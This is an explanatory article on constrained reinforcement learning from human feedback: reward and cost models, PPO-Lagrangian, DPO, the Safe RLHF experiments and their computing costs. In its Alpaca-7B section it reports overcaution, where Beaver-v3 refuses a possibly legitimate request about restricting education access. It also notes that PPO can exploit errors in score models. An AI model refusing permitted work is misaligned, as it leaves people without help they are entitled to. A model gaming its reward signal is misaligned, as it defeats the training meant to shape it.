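# Why constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback is costly and unstable, and the alternatives to it

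## Preference training with a safety limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its responses are better. Constrained RLHF uses two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a set limit. The usual procedure alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting a penalty weight on harm. Researchers disagree about whether the results justify the computation required and the difficulty of getting the training to stabilize.

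A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining on a large body of text leaves it good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a pretrained Llama model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It starts with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Developers fix this through post-training, which Lambert says now has three parts: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a checker can verify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant method for preference fine-tuning, and it accounted for most of the interest in post-training when ChatGPT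 appeared.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

The best-known version of the recipe is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour. They then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the resulting model continues training. This copy is called the policy in reinforcement learning and is written π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref.

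Demonstrations are slow to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

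To turn pairs into a score, nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores 2 points higher than the other is preferred 88% of the time. The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

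The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. This is harmless for a reward, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. It becomes a problem when a score must stay below a fixed number.

### What a PPO step does

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. Developers add a restraint and maximise

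E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they part, and β sets how much each unit of drift costs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the restraint. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

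Sampling discrete tokens blocks the gradient from the reward model back to the policy, so developers use reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

1. **Sample.** The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no human labels at this stage; Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 of them.
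2. **Score.** The reward model reads the finished response and returns one number, which counts as reward at the last token. Every token also carries its own share of the KL penalty.
3. **Estimate the advantage.** A further network, the critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is an estimate of how much better or worse things turned out than the critic predicted, and so of whether that token was a good choice.
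4. **Update, with a clip.** Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, but only within bounds.

The clip works on the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the sample. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Once its probability has risen by 20%, pushing it further adds nothing to the objective, so the incentive to push disappears. The same holds in the other direction for a token with a negative advantage. This lets developers make several passes over one batch before throwing it away and sampling again.

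Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The unclipped version averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, because it did so badly on one task. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units, so these scores do not carry over to language models. They do show that PPO limits step size to prevent a failure its inventors had seen.

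The pipeline worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Adding the limit

A single reward has to represent everything people want from a response, and some of those wants conflict. Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict when users asked for something potentially harmful. They prioritized helpfulness in training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, and left the hard design decisions to later work.

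Constrained RLHF gives harm its own score. Developers train a second network, the cost model c(x, y), on judgments about which of two responses is more harmful. These comparisons don't set a zero point, so a limit such as "keep the cost below 0" has no meaning on its own. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set the zero point by also having annotators label each response safe or unsafe, and they train the cost model to give safe responses negative scores and unsafe ones positive scores. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead require the trained model to beat the reference model on safety by a chosen margin. Shifting the scale doesn't change the difference between the two models' scores, so this method doesn't need a zero point.

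With both scores available, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ limit

The safety limit applies to the average harmfulness of a policy's responses. Dai and colleagues first stated a stricter constraint, that every response to every prompt be harmless, but replaced it with the average because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter version. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit and still produce some harmful responses, provided enough harmless ones offset them.

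The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c(x, y)] − limit)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. With λ fixed, the problem is ordinary RLHF with r − λc in place of r. If λ is too low, the best policy for that combined reward breaks the limit, and if it is too high, the policy gives up helpfulness that the limit would have allowed.

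In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call the right value of λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". They prove that the expected cost of the best policy never rises as λ grows, and that if the right λ is above zero, the best policy's expected cost exactly equals the limit. When ordinary RLHF would have met the limit anyway, the right λ is zero. All this assumes that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, which is a mild condition if the model can refuse.

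Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the usual approach is a primal-dual method, which alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy a little for the current λ. It then measures the policy's average cost and raises λ if the cost is over the limit or lowers λ if the cost is under it. Safe RLHF uses the version called PPO-Lagrangian, in which PPO makes the policy update.

### The best policy in closed form

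For any fixed λ, the best policy has an exact formula:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x)

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with its net score r − λc, divided by Z_λ(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factor stays near 1 when β is large and moves further from 1 as β shrinks.

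Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation, and it is short. For a single prompt, and leaving out the constant λ·limit, the Lagrangian of any policy π rearranges to

β·log Z_λ(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy.

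Training is still necessary despite the formula, because Z_λ(x) is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) also stresses that the formula describes the best of all possible distributions, while a neural network can represent only some of them, and training may not find the best of those.

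### Direct preference optimization as the case λ = 0

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula without ever computing the sum. Set λ = 0, so that harm plays no part, and take logarithms of both sides. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β·log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The same indifference to constants that makes a safety limit awkward is what makes the trick possible. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, the reference model and the human preference pairs, and nothing else:

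−log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers minimise the loss over a fixed set of pairs, as in supervised training. They don't need a separate reward model or a critic, and they don't have to sample from the policy during training.

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the reference model does not favour the rejected response too heavily, according to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, the limit is odds of about 7.4 to 1. The cancellation holds at any odds, but above this limit the KL penalty outweighs the reward, and even the ideal RLHF policy ranks the rejected response first. A policy can then lower its DPO loss while still preferring the rejected response.

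When λ is above zero, DPO cannot be applied directly. Its derivation still holds with r − λc in place of r, but training would then require preference pairs ranked by r − λc, and the annotators ranked them by helpfulness instead.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. A full answer has r = 2 and c = 1, and a refusal has r = 0 and c = −1. The reference model gives each response a probability of one half, and β = 1.

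Without a limit, the full answer gets weight e² ≈ 7.39 and the refusal gets weight 1, so the best policy gives the full answer with probability 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88. The policy's expected cost is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the expected cost must be at most 0, the net scores become 2 − λ for the full answer and λ for the refusal, and the policy gives the full answer with probability σ(2 − 2λ).

| λ | Probability of full answer | Expected reward | Expected cost |
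|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.76 |

At λ = 1, the two net scores are equal, the policy splits evenly, and the expected cost equals the limit. At λ = 0.5, the policy is still over the limit. At λ = 2, the policy mostly refuses, which makes it safer than the limit requires but much less helpful.

The limit lowers the full objective, reward minus KL penalty, from 1.43 to 1.00. The multiplier λ estimates how much the objective changes when the limit changes slightly. If the limit rises from 0 to 0.1, the best policy answers in full 55% of the time, and the objective rises to about 1.095. The gain is close to 0.1, which is λ times the change in the limit.

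The example also shows how little an average promises. The policy that meets the limit still gives the costly answer half the time.

### The question in dispute

Finding λ takes a line of arithmetic with two responses, but with a real language model, checking a single value exactly would require training a policy to its optimum for that value and then measuring its cost. The primal-dual method avoids this by updating λ after only a little policy training, but the policy then learns from a reward that keeps changing. The dispute is over whether alternating between policy and multiplier updates is worth the computation and instability.

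Dai and colleagues defend adjusting the multiplier λ to follow the measured harm, because developers then don't have to fix a ratio in advance and risk overemphasising one aim at the other's expense. Liu and colleagues call constrained RLHF "computationally expensive and often unstable", and they replace PPO with a DPO-style loss while continuing to adjust λ. Huang and colleagues compute λ first, from scored samples of the reference model's responses, and then train the language model once. Chittepu and colleagues also compute λ beforehand, but they don't change the model's weights. They use the combined score to choose among responses as the model generates them. Li and colleagues keep adjusting λ during training but correct each update with a prediction of the next, so that the final policy, which is the one developers deploy, ends up near the optimum.

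## The case for constrained reinforcement learning

The main argument for adjusting the multiplier during training comes from Dai and colleagues at Peking University, who were the first to try it on a language model. They argue that people judge responses more consistently when asked about helpfulness and harm separately. Training can then use these separate judgments to balance the two aims automatically, and developers only have to specify how much harm they will accept. The group's 2023 Safe RLHF experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters.

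### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and another gives advice on planning and mindset. To pick the better response, an annotator must decide how to weigh completeness against safety, and careful annotators can disagree about that.

Annotators for Dai and colleagues don't have to make that decision. They first label a response safe if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, which include privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness, ignoring harm, and once for harmlessness, ignoring helpfulness. The advice ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Because the labels keep the two aims separate, the conflict between them has to be resolved during training.

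To test whether separate labels were more consistent, the researchers also collected a single overall preference on responses from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Random choices between two responses would agree about half the time, so these gains of 5 to 7 points are larger than they look. In spot checks, the researchers agreed with at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The 90% figure is weaker evidence because the researchers only accepted batches of labels that reached it.

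Much of the same team released *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset labelled in this way, with 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the level that Safe RLHF's annotators reached with one combined label. The two projects labelled different material, so this doesn't overturn the direct comparison, but it suggests that separate questions alone won't make rankings consistent. OpenAI's contractors, who gave a single overall ranking on a different mix of prompts, had agreed about 73% of the time. In *BeaverTails*, agreement was highest on the plain safe-or-unsafe label, at 81.68%, and Safe RLHF relies on that label to set the zero point of its cost score.

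### A cost score with a meaningful zero

The reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings with the usual pairwise loss. The cost model uses the same kind of loss on the harmlessness rankings, but Dai and colleagues add a term for each safety label:

−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(x, y₂))

Here y₁ is the more harmful response and y₂ the less harmful one, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term ranks the two responses by harmfulness, and the label terms set zero as the boundary between the scores of safe and unsafe responses.

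Suppose the model gives an unsafe response y₁ a cost of 3 and a safe response y₂ a cost of 1. The order is right and the comparison term is only 0.13, but the total loss is 1.49, mostly because the safe response has a positive cost when it should have a negative one. Lowering both costs by 2, to 1 and −1, leaves the comparison term unchanged but reduces the total loss to 0.75. The same shift would not change the loss of an ordinary reward model.

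Dai and colleagues show that this is still a Bradley-Terry model, with each response compared to a hypothetical borderline response whose cost is zero. An unsafe response is one that is more harmful than the borderline response, and the model gives that outcome a probability of σ(c). Each safety label therefore works like one more comparison against the same fixed point, and nobody has to write the borderline response.

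The safety labels made the cost model much more accurate. When the researchers trained it on first-round comparisons alone, it ordered 69.5% of test pairs correctly but scored only 55.4% of responses on the right side of zero. Adding the labels raised these figures to 74.47% and 95.62%. Accuracy on the safety labels then fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, after the data included prompts from deliberate attacks. The multiplier responds only to the cost model's scores, so if the model scores a harmful response as safe, training treats it as safe.

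### One update for two scores

Safe RLHF's limit applies to the average cost, but developers can make it stricter by lowering it below zero. Suppose every harmful response has a cost of 5 and every harmless one has a cost of −5. A limit of 0 would allow half the responses to be harmful, while a limit of −3 would allow one in five. Dai and colleagues used 0 in their first round and −3 afterwards.

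For each batch of responses, the method estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, and builds PPO's clipped objective from each. The policy update then maximises

(clipped reward objective − λ · clipped cost objective) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ turns the two coefficients into shares that add up to 1. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 4, cost gets 80%. Without the division, increasing λ would also enlarge the whole update.

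The division has a less obvious effect on the KL penalty. Write k for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the quantity that the penalty averages. Safe RLHF subtracts βk from the reward and also adds βk to the cost. Leaving the clip aside, the combined score is

(r − βk − λ(c + βk)) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − βk

The weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference model therefore stays at β regardless of λ, while the scores it is balanced against are scaled down. The standard Lagrangian keeps r − λc at full size. By comparison, Safe RLHF's drift penalty is 1 + λ times as strong, so a heavier safety penalty also keeps the policy closer to where it started. Safe RLHF further limits drift by adding a supervised loss on the instruction data used to train the starting model.

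### How the multiplier moves

After the policy update, the multiplier changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − limit)

where α is a learning rate. The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, which smooths out chance differences between batches. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero.

In the first round, α was 0.01 and λ started at 1. If the average cost is 2 points over the limit, λ rises from 1 to 1.02. The step in ln λ is proportional to λ, so the same excess would raise λ from 4 to 4.33.

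Dai and colleagues contrast this with weights that developers set by hand. They cite Llama 2 as an example and argue that hand-set weights are hard to adapt quickly to a new use. A limit is also easier to interpret than a weight. A cost of zero marks the boundary between what annotators call safe and unsafe, whereas the meaning of a weight of 2 depends on the scales of two learned scores, which can change when either model is retrained.

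### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, Meta's LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 instruction examples. They chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, which makes progress easy to see. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt, had annotators label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained PPO step. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

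Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful responses from the current model and added the prompts that succeeded to the training data. Beaver-v1 declined to name the ideal murder weapon, then discussed knives and guns, and then declined again. It also wrote a short program that used race to decide whether someone would make a good government official. Beaver-v3 refused both requests.

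On the researchers' evaluation set, annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also computed Elo ratings, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. In human evaluations, Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 points higher on harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gaps were 244.91 and 268.31 points, or win rates of about 80% and 82%.

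This is strong evidence that the whole pipeline can make an unsafe model much safer without making it less helpful on the same prompts. But Alpaca-7B left a lot of room for improvement, and the evaluation prompts resembled the training prompts. Some covered the same 14 categories, some came from public datasets, and the rest were a tenth of the successful attacks. The paper doesn't report how often the models refuse harmless requests, though one of its examples suggests that this rate matters. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some and Beaver-v3 refused. The researchers present the refusal as a repair, but the request might be legitimate, for example from a student preparing for a debate. They also worked only with single-turn conversations and describe the financial costs as substantial.

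### What produced the gains

The prompts, the labels, both score models and the policy all changed over the three rounds, so we can't tell how much the multiplier contributed to the fall to 2.45%. The experiments in *BeaverTails* come closer to isolating its effect. Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in several ways and had GPT-4 compare each result with the original model. Two versions kept the adaptive multiplier but replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm.

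| Training method | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Adaptive multiplier, highest classifier probability as cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Adaptive multiplier, mean classifier probability as cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on one combined preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

Both classifier versions did worse on harmlessness than PPO with no separate cost. An adaptive multiplier evidently helps little when the measure of harm is poor. Ji and colleagues suggest that averaging did worst because the number of categories a response falls into is a bad guide to how harmful it is. A response can be mildly harmful in several categories or severely harmful in one.

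Safe RLHF also beat PPO trained on combined preference labels, by 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. The two differed in both labels and training method, so the gap may not come from the training method alone. It also depends on the quality of the combined labels, which later data from the same group suggests was poor.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. People and an AI system labelled it jointly, which the researchers say made the labels more consistent. The dataset includes separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as a single combined preference, for 166,800 pairs of responses. The researchers trained Alpaca-style versions of LLaMA-7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using ordinary RLHF with the combined preferences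 and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. Each cell below gives the win rate over the untrained version on helpfulness, then on harmlessness.

| Base model | Safe RLHF, BeaverTails data | Ordinary RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF data | Safe RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 76.8%, 83.7% | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.7%, 63.8% | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.9%, 77.1% | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

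Safe RLHF still beats ordinary RLHF when both use the new data, but only by 3 to 6 points on helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 on harmlessness. Ordinary RLHF on the new data beats Safe RLHF on the old data in all six comparisons. This is partly expected for the two newer models, because the BeaverTails responses all came from the original Alpaca-7B. Even so, better data mattered at least as much here as the choice between one preference and two, and a good part of Safe RLHF's early lead probably came from noise in the combined labels used to train ordinary RLHF.

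### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the multiplier needs to change during training, which none of these experiments does. They kept the separate reward and cost models but trained with r − νc, where the weight ν is fixed. They tried values of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and compared each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. According to the first version of the paper, GPT-4 was the judge.

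Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. The authors conclude that a fixed weight can't balance the two aims as well as one that adjusts to the measured harm.

This comparison is the main evidence for an adaptive multiplier, and it was fair in some respects. PPO can overtrain by exploiting errors in the score models, so the researchers picked a good checkpoint from each run for every method. To choose the checkpoints, they used a small human evaluation, along with reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds.

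However, Dai and colleagues tested only seven weights across four orders of magnitude, and only two fall in the range that matters, between 0.5 and 5. An obvious next step would have been to try 0.7, 1.5 and 3, or to train from the start with the value at which the adaptive run settled, but they report neither. They also report no repeated runs, which would show how much the win rates vary by chance. The adaptive method also has settings, including the limit, the starting multiplier and its learning rate. The paper lists the chosen values but not how many others the researchers tried.

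There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that adapting λ beats every fixed value. In the idealised problem, the best policy under the safety limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed λ. An adaptive run that settles down ends up training with a nearly constant λ. It can find a good value without a search, but if training were exact, it couldn't beat the best fixed value at the same safety level. If Safe RLHF really did better than every fixed λ, the advantage must come from something the idealised problem leaves out. Perhaps a finite training run produces a better policy when the penalty starts high and falls later.

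The two methods may have differed in more than adaptivity. Safe RLHF divides its combined reward by 1 + ν, but the fixed-weight reward, as Dai and colleagues write it, does not. With ν = 100, cost differences therefore become a hundred times larger while the KL penalty stays the same, so the penalty does very little to keep the policy near the reference model. This could explain some of the poor results at high weights, and a fairer test would rescale both methods in the same way.

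So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's. In one adaptive run, Safe RLHF found a better balance than any of seven fixed weights did, which is convenient because each fixed weight requires its own training run. The experiment does not show whether a carefully chosen fixed weight would do just as well.

### Extension to images

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, three models of about 7 billion parameters that take images as well as text. They first needed new data, because the images in existing safety datasets had little influence on whether a prompt was harmful. Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, pairs images from web searches with generated prompts in 20 categories of harm. Safe-or-unsafe labels proved unreliable because annotators attended to different parts of the same image, so the researchers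 graded harm as minor, moderate or severe.

The Safe RLHF-V paper compared each trained model with its original on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Every trained model won more than half the comparisons on both safety and helpfulness on every benchmark, but the margins varied widely. For LLaVA-1.5, the safety win rate ranged from 57.9% on BeaverTails-V to 85.2% on VLGuard. A model trained with PPO for safety alone reached 95.7% on BeaverTails-V, so the balanced model was far from the safest available. The judge's instructions also affect these results, because they favour models that explain themselves at length. On a harmlessness scale from −3 to 3, a bare refusal gets 0, a refusal with a brief reason can get 1, and only detailed reasoning earns 2 or 3.

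The researchers then trained Qwen2-VL with various fixed multipliers, and with an adaptive multiplier started from different values. As the fixed multiplier changed, the win rates on helpfulness and safety followed a roughly parabolic curve, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive multiplier, both win rates ended at around 70% whatever the starting value. This is better evidence than the 2023 comparison that adapting the multiplier helps in practice, because it shows directly that a poor starting value does little harm. Ji and colleagues also say that a fixed multiplier can hardly do well on both aims unless its value is carefully chosen, which implies that a well-chosen one might.

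Ji and colleagues found that training with images was highly unstable and that the original way of updating λ could make the model collapse, so they put a ceiling on λ. In the training run they describe, λ rose quickly to the ceiling and stayed there while the model became safer. λ then oscillated along with the reward and the cost, and finally fell to zero. While λ is at the ceiling, the method is training with a fixed weight, which developers have to choose in advance.

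## Where the computing and labelling costs come from

Much of the expense of constrained RLHF is common to all RLHF and comes from the human comparisons, the reward model and the fresh responses that PPO needs throughout training. The constraint adds a second set of judgments and more networks to train and store. In Safe RLHF, it requires no extra sampling, because the multiplier update reuses the cost scores of responses that PPO has already generated.

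| Stage | Ordinary RLHF | Added by the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One comparison per pair of responses | A second comparison per pair and a safety label per response |
| Score models | Reward model | Cost model |
| Sampling | Responses from the current policy | Nothing |
| Scoring | Reference model, reward model, critic | Cost model, second critic |
| Updates | Policy, critic | Second critic, multiplier |
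| Repeated rounds | All of the above again | The additions again |
| Tuning | Learning rates, KL penalty, clip | Limit, starting multiplier, multiplier's learning rate |

Most of the additions come from scoring harm separately rather than from enforcing a limit on it. Developers who combine reward and cost with a fixed weight still need the extra labels and the cost model, and they usually have to try several weights.

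### Labels

Dai and colleagues recruited their annotators through a data annotation company. About 200 candidates took a test, which the researchers marked against their own answers. The 70 who scored at least 90% did the labelling, for an estimated average of between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour.

Each prompt came with three to six responses. Six responses make 15 pairs, so a single overall preference would take 15 judgments. Safe RLHF takes 36, because annotators make two comparisons for each pair and give each of the six responses a safety label. With three responses, the count rises from 3 to 9. The constraint multiplies the number of judgments by 2.4 to 3. Labelling time probably rises by less, since an annotator can read a pair once and answer both questions about it.

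The hourly wage also excludes a lot of supervision. Annotators found it hard to distinguish helpfulness from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote one guide to the categories of harm and another to the two rankings. The company's reviewers checked every batch, and the researchers then re-examined at least a tenth of it. The two groups met, sometimes daily, to settle ambiguous cases.

Later researchers have often avoided these costs altogether by reusing published data and models. Huang and colleagues, for example, used about 30,000 of the published comparisons and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. Their computing figures therefore exclude the labelling and the training of both models.

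### Score models and repeated rounds

Safe RLHF's reward and cost models are as large as the policy. Each starts as a copy of LLaMA-7B, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, and is trained for two passes over the comparisons. Dai and colleagues trained a new pair in each of their three rounds, and another pair on data from all three rounds for evaluation. In total, they trained four reward models and four cost models, each with 7 billion parameters, in addition to the policies and critics.

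The researchers repeated the process because prompts that defeated an old model might no longer work on the new one, so they needed an up-to-date model to attack at the start of each later round. Developers of ordinary RLHF can have the same reason to gather fresh data, so the repetition isn't due to the constraint. But the constraint makes each repetition cost more, because there are two sets of labels and two score models to renew.

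### Memory for 7-billion-parameter networks

A frozen network needs memory only for its weights. Each weight takes 2 bytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so a network with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB.

Training takes much more memory. A common setup stores 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each step. The same network takes 112 GB in this setup. Adding up the networks for each method gives these totals.

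| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| Constrained RL without critics | Policy | Reference, reward, cost | 154 GB |
| Ordinary PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward | 252 GB |
| PPO with a fixed weight on cost | Policy, critic | Reference, reward, cost | 266 GB |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Policy, two critics | Reference, reward, cost | 378 GB |

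These totals leave out the working memory for sampling and the activations, which are the intermediate results a network keeps to compute gradients. Even without these, PPO-Lagrangian would need at least five 80 GB GPUs, ordinary PPO at least four, and DPO at least two.

Adding the constraint to ordinary PPO increases memory use by half, or 126 GB. The second critic takes up 112 GB of that, and the cost model takes up the other 14 GB. Constrained training without critics, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, needs less memory than ordinary PPO.

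The 378 GB figure assumes a full-size critic for each score. Safe RLHF estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost, so it needs two predictions at every token. A single network with two outputs could supply both, which would reduce the total to 266 GB. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) also learned a separate prediction for each score in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, another early work on the method. With separate predictions, a change in λ affects only how training combines the two advantages, whereas a critic trained to predict r − λc would be out of date after every change.

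### Making the networks fit

Developers rarely have to fit all of this memory on one GPU, and they can also reduce the total. The most effective way to reduce it is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters, so only the adapters need 16 bytes per parameter. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

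A network trained with adapters takes little more memory than a frozen one, so the six networks of PPO-Lagrangian need about 84 GB. Switching off the policy's adapter recovers the reference model, so developers don't need a separate copy of it, which reduces the total to about 70 GB. With adapters, the constraint adds 28 GB to PPO instead of 126 GB. However, small adapters restrict how far training can change the network, so a result with adapters may not match one from full training.

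Sharding spreads the weights, gradients and optimiser data over several GPUs. PPO-Lagrangian's 378 GB, split evenly among eight GPUs, comes to about 47 GB on each. The total memory stays the same, and the GPUs spend time exchanging pieces of the networks as they compute.

Offloading keeps data in the computer's main memory until the GPU needs it. This works well for the reward and cost models, which run once per batch. Fetching one of them takes just over half a second over a link that carries 25 GB a second. Offloading doesn't suit the policy during sampling, because the GPU needs all the policy's weights again for every token. Fetching them each time would add almost five minutes to a 512-token response.

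When the policy is small, the frozen reward and cost models can take up most of the memory. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran constrained RLHF on a single 24 GB gaming GPU. They used adapters to train the policy, Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, but the reward and cost models had 7 billion parameters each. At 2 bytes per parameter, those two models would take 28 GB, more than the card holds, so running them on it requires lower precision, offloading or loading them one at a time.

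### Why sampling is slow

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Its speed usually depends on how fast the GPU can read its memory, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, because the GPU has to reload the weights for each token. If a 7-billion-parameter policy runs on a GPU that reads 2 terabytes a second, loading its 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds, so a 512-token response takes at least 3.6 seconds. The reward model receives the finished response, so it can process all 512 tokens in one pass.

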